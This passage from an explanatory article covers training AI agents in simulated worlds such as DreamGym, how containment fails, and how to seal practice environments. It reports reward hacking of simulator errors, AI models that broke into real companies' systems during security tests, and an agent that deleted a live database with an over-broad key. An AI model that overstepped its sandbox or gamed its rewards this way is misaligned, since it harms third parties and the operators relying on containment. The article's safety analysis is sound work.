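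The researchers also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, that did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the live sites. A program generated more than 3.1 million training examples by clicking, typing and selecting options semi-randomly on web pages. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful data afterwards, which protects the model but doesn't reverse any effects of the program's actions on those pages.

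### Training on generated experience

Chen and colleagues went further and trained agents on a model's predictions of how software would respond. Their reasons include the danger of irreversible actions, such as deleting an item on a real website, as well as cost and speed. In their system, DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter language model receives a simplified text version of the page, the agent's action, the history so far and a few similar recorded examples. It writes out its reasoning, then the next page and the reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

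DreamGym also generates new tasks by varying those on which the agent's results are mixed. It measures how mixed they are by the variance of the rewards. If four of eight attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. If one succeeds, it is about 0.11. If all succeed, it is zero, and the agent has little left to learn from that task.

The researchers tested the trained agents on WebShop, on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and on 165 WebArena tasks. The table gives the range of success rates across three language models and two learning algorithms:

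| Training | Practice steps in the test environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test environment | 80,000 | 60–68% | 47–81% | 5–7% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 58–68% | 41–73% | 9–15% |
| DreamGym first, then the test environment | 5,000 | 64–75% | 49–82% | 10–14% |

On WebShop, generated experience was about as good as real experience. On ALFWorld it was worse in all six comparisons, by 2 to 9 percentage points. On WebArena it roughly doubled a very low success rate, partly because ordinary training there was so slow. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30 percent on WebArena, but its table doesn't support this. The last row is the most useful result, because agents trained on generated experience and then given a little practice in the test environment usually did better than agents that had practised only there, with a sixteenth of the steps in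 that environment.

The zero in the table excludes the recordings of people and other agents in these environments that DreamGym's model first learned from. These included 4,800 rollouts for WebArena, some from a policy that acted at random. All three test environments are also substitutes for real ones. DreamGym therefore shows that an agent can move from a predicted world to a copied or imitated one, which is a smaller step than moving to a live website with real customers.

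Chen and colleagues also prove that training in the predicted world improves real performance if the predicted gain exceeds the sum of two allowances, one for the size of the policy update and one for the model's errors. The allowance for the model's errors comes from a loose version of the simulation lemma. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, correct rewards and a largest one-step error of 0.01, that allowance is 3.6. An agent can earn at most 1 on a task, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement in this case. Chen and colleagues say that the model's errors can be very small in practice, but a single unmodelled rule could bring the largest one-step error close to 1.

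DreamGym has no safety cost either, and its agents can learn to exploit the model's errors as robots do.

### How later systems check their predictions

Several later systems also use a language model to simulate the tools, and sometimes the user. A simulated tool can give inconsistent answers, for example by listing a file in one answer and reporting it missing in the next. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this by keeping a list of earlier requests and answers, so the model can give the same answer to an equivalent request.

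Researchers usually check simulated tools indirectly, by training an agent with them and measuring how well it then performs, rather than comparing each prediction with the real tool's output. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) tracks agents as they train in simulated and real versions of OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulator needs only to be reasonable and consistent. It cites ZeroSearch, in which agents that practised with a simulated search engine did about as well as agents that used a real one, and sometimes better.

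That argument is convincing for skills such as searching, because an agent can learn to write a good query even if the results are fictional. It is weaker for avoiding irreversible harm, which often depends on a specific fact about the system, such as whether the delete command also removes the backups.

### One transfer of funds

Suppose a bookkeeping agent receives an €8,000 invoice that lists a fraudster's account number. The agent's company requires a second person to approve any payment above €5,000, and the bank carries out transfers overnight.

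| | Isolated copy of the accounting software | Hand-built imitation | Language-model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Holds the payment for approval, if the copy has the same settings and the agent has the same rights as in real use | Holds it only if the programmer knew the rule | May report success, because the command doesn't mention the rule |
| Delays | Shows the payment as pending, but has no bank to complete it | May deduct the money at once | May predict an overnight delay in one answer and an instant transfer in the next |
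| Other people | Nobody responds | Respond as the programmer scripted | Can play the approver or the unpaid supplier, but has to guess what they would do |

An agent that practised on a simulated bank with instant payments has learned that a successful transfer lowers the balance immediately. The real bank does not update the balance until the next morning, so the agent may conclude that the payment failed and send another €8,000, doubling the loss.

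The copy has a different weakness. It treats the fraudster's account number like any other, so the agent gets full reward for paying it unless an engineer has marked that account as a hazard. A language model could at least predict that a supplier would write to ask where the money is. An engineer could use such predictions to collect possible problems, as with ToolEmu, and then build the plausible ones into the copy. The company can easily check the delay by making a real one-cent transfer between two of its own accounts.

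### A practice environment has to be sealed

All of this assumes that simulated actions have no real effects, the last of the four conditions for simulated exploration. In 2026, AI companies discovered that some of their test environments didn't meet that condition.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

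In a similar case, Google's Gemini accessed three companies' protected systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google says the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that no damage resulted. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the name of a fictional company in one of its tests accidentally matched a real domain.

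A leak like this can be worse than an ordinary error in real use, because the agent has been told that its actions have no real consequences. Training would also create more opportunities for leaks. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, and at that rate a million practice runs would produce about 21. The rate was probably higher in environments that were actually online.

Live credentials can also let an agent in a test environment damage real systems. In April 2026, an agent working for the startup PocketOS deleted the company's live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the error should have been contained in staging, a test version of the software. Railway, which hosted the data, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used a stored access key valid for everything in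 the customer's account, although Railway also offered keys limited to a single project. Railway later recovered the data.

The environment itself, not the prompt, must therefore make real effects impossible. The practice machine should have no connection to outside networks, and engineers should test this before each series of runs. Passwords and keys inside it should not work anywhere else. Invented companies should have web addresses that nobody can register, such as those ending in .example, which internet standards reserve for this purpose. Rechecking that an invented name is still free is a weaker safeguard, because someone can register it the next day.

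Sealing the environment also cuts the agent off from the bank, the supplier and anyone else whose responses it might need to learn about. Developers have to simulate those responses or wait for supervised real use, where it helps if the system can reverse mistakes. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those requested through the route the agent used. A bank or an email service could hold an agent's transfers and messages in the same way, but only for as long as the people waiting for them will accept.
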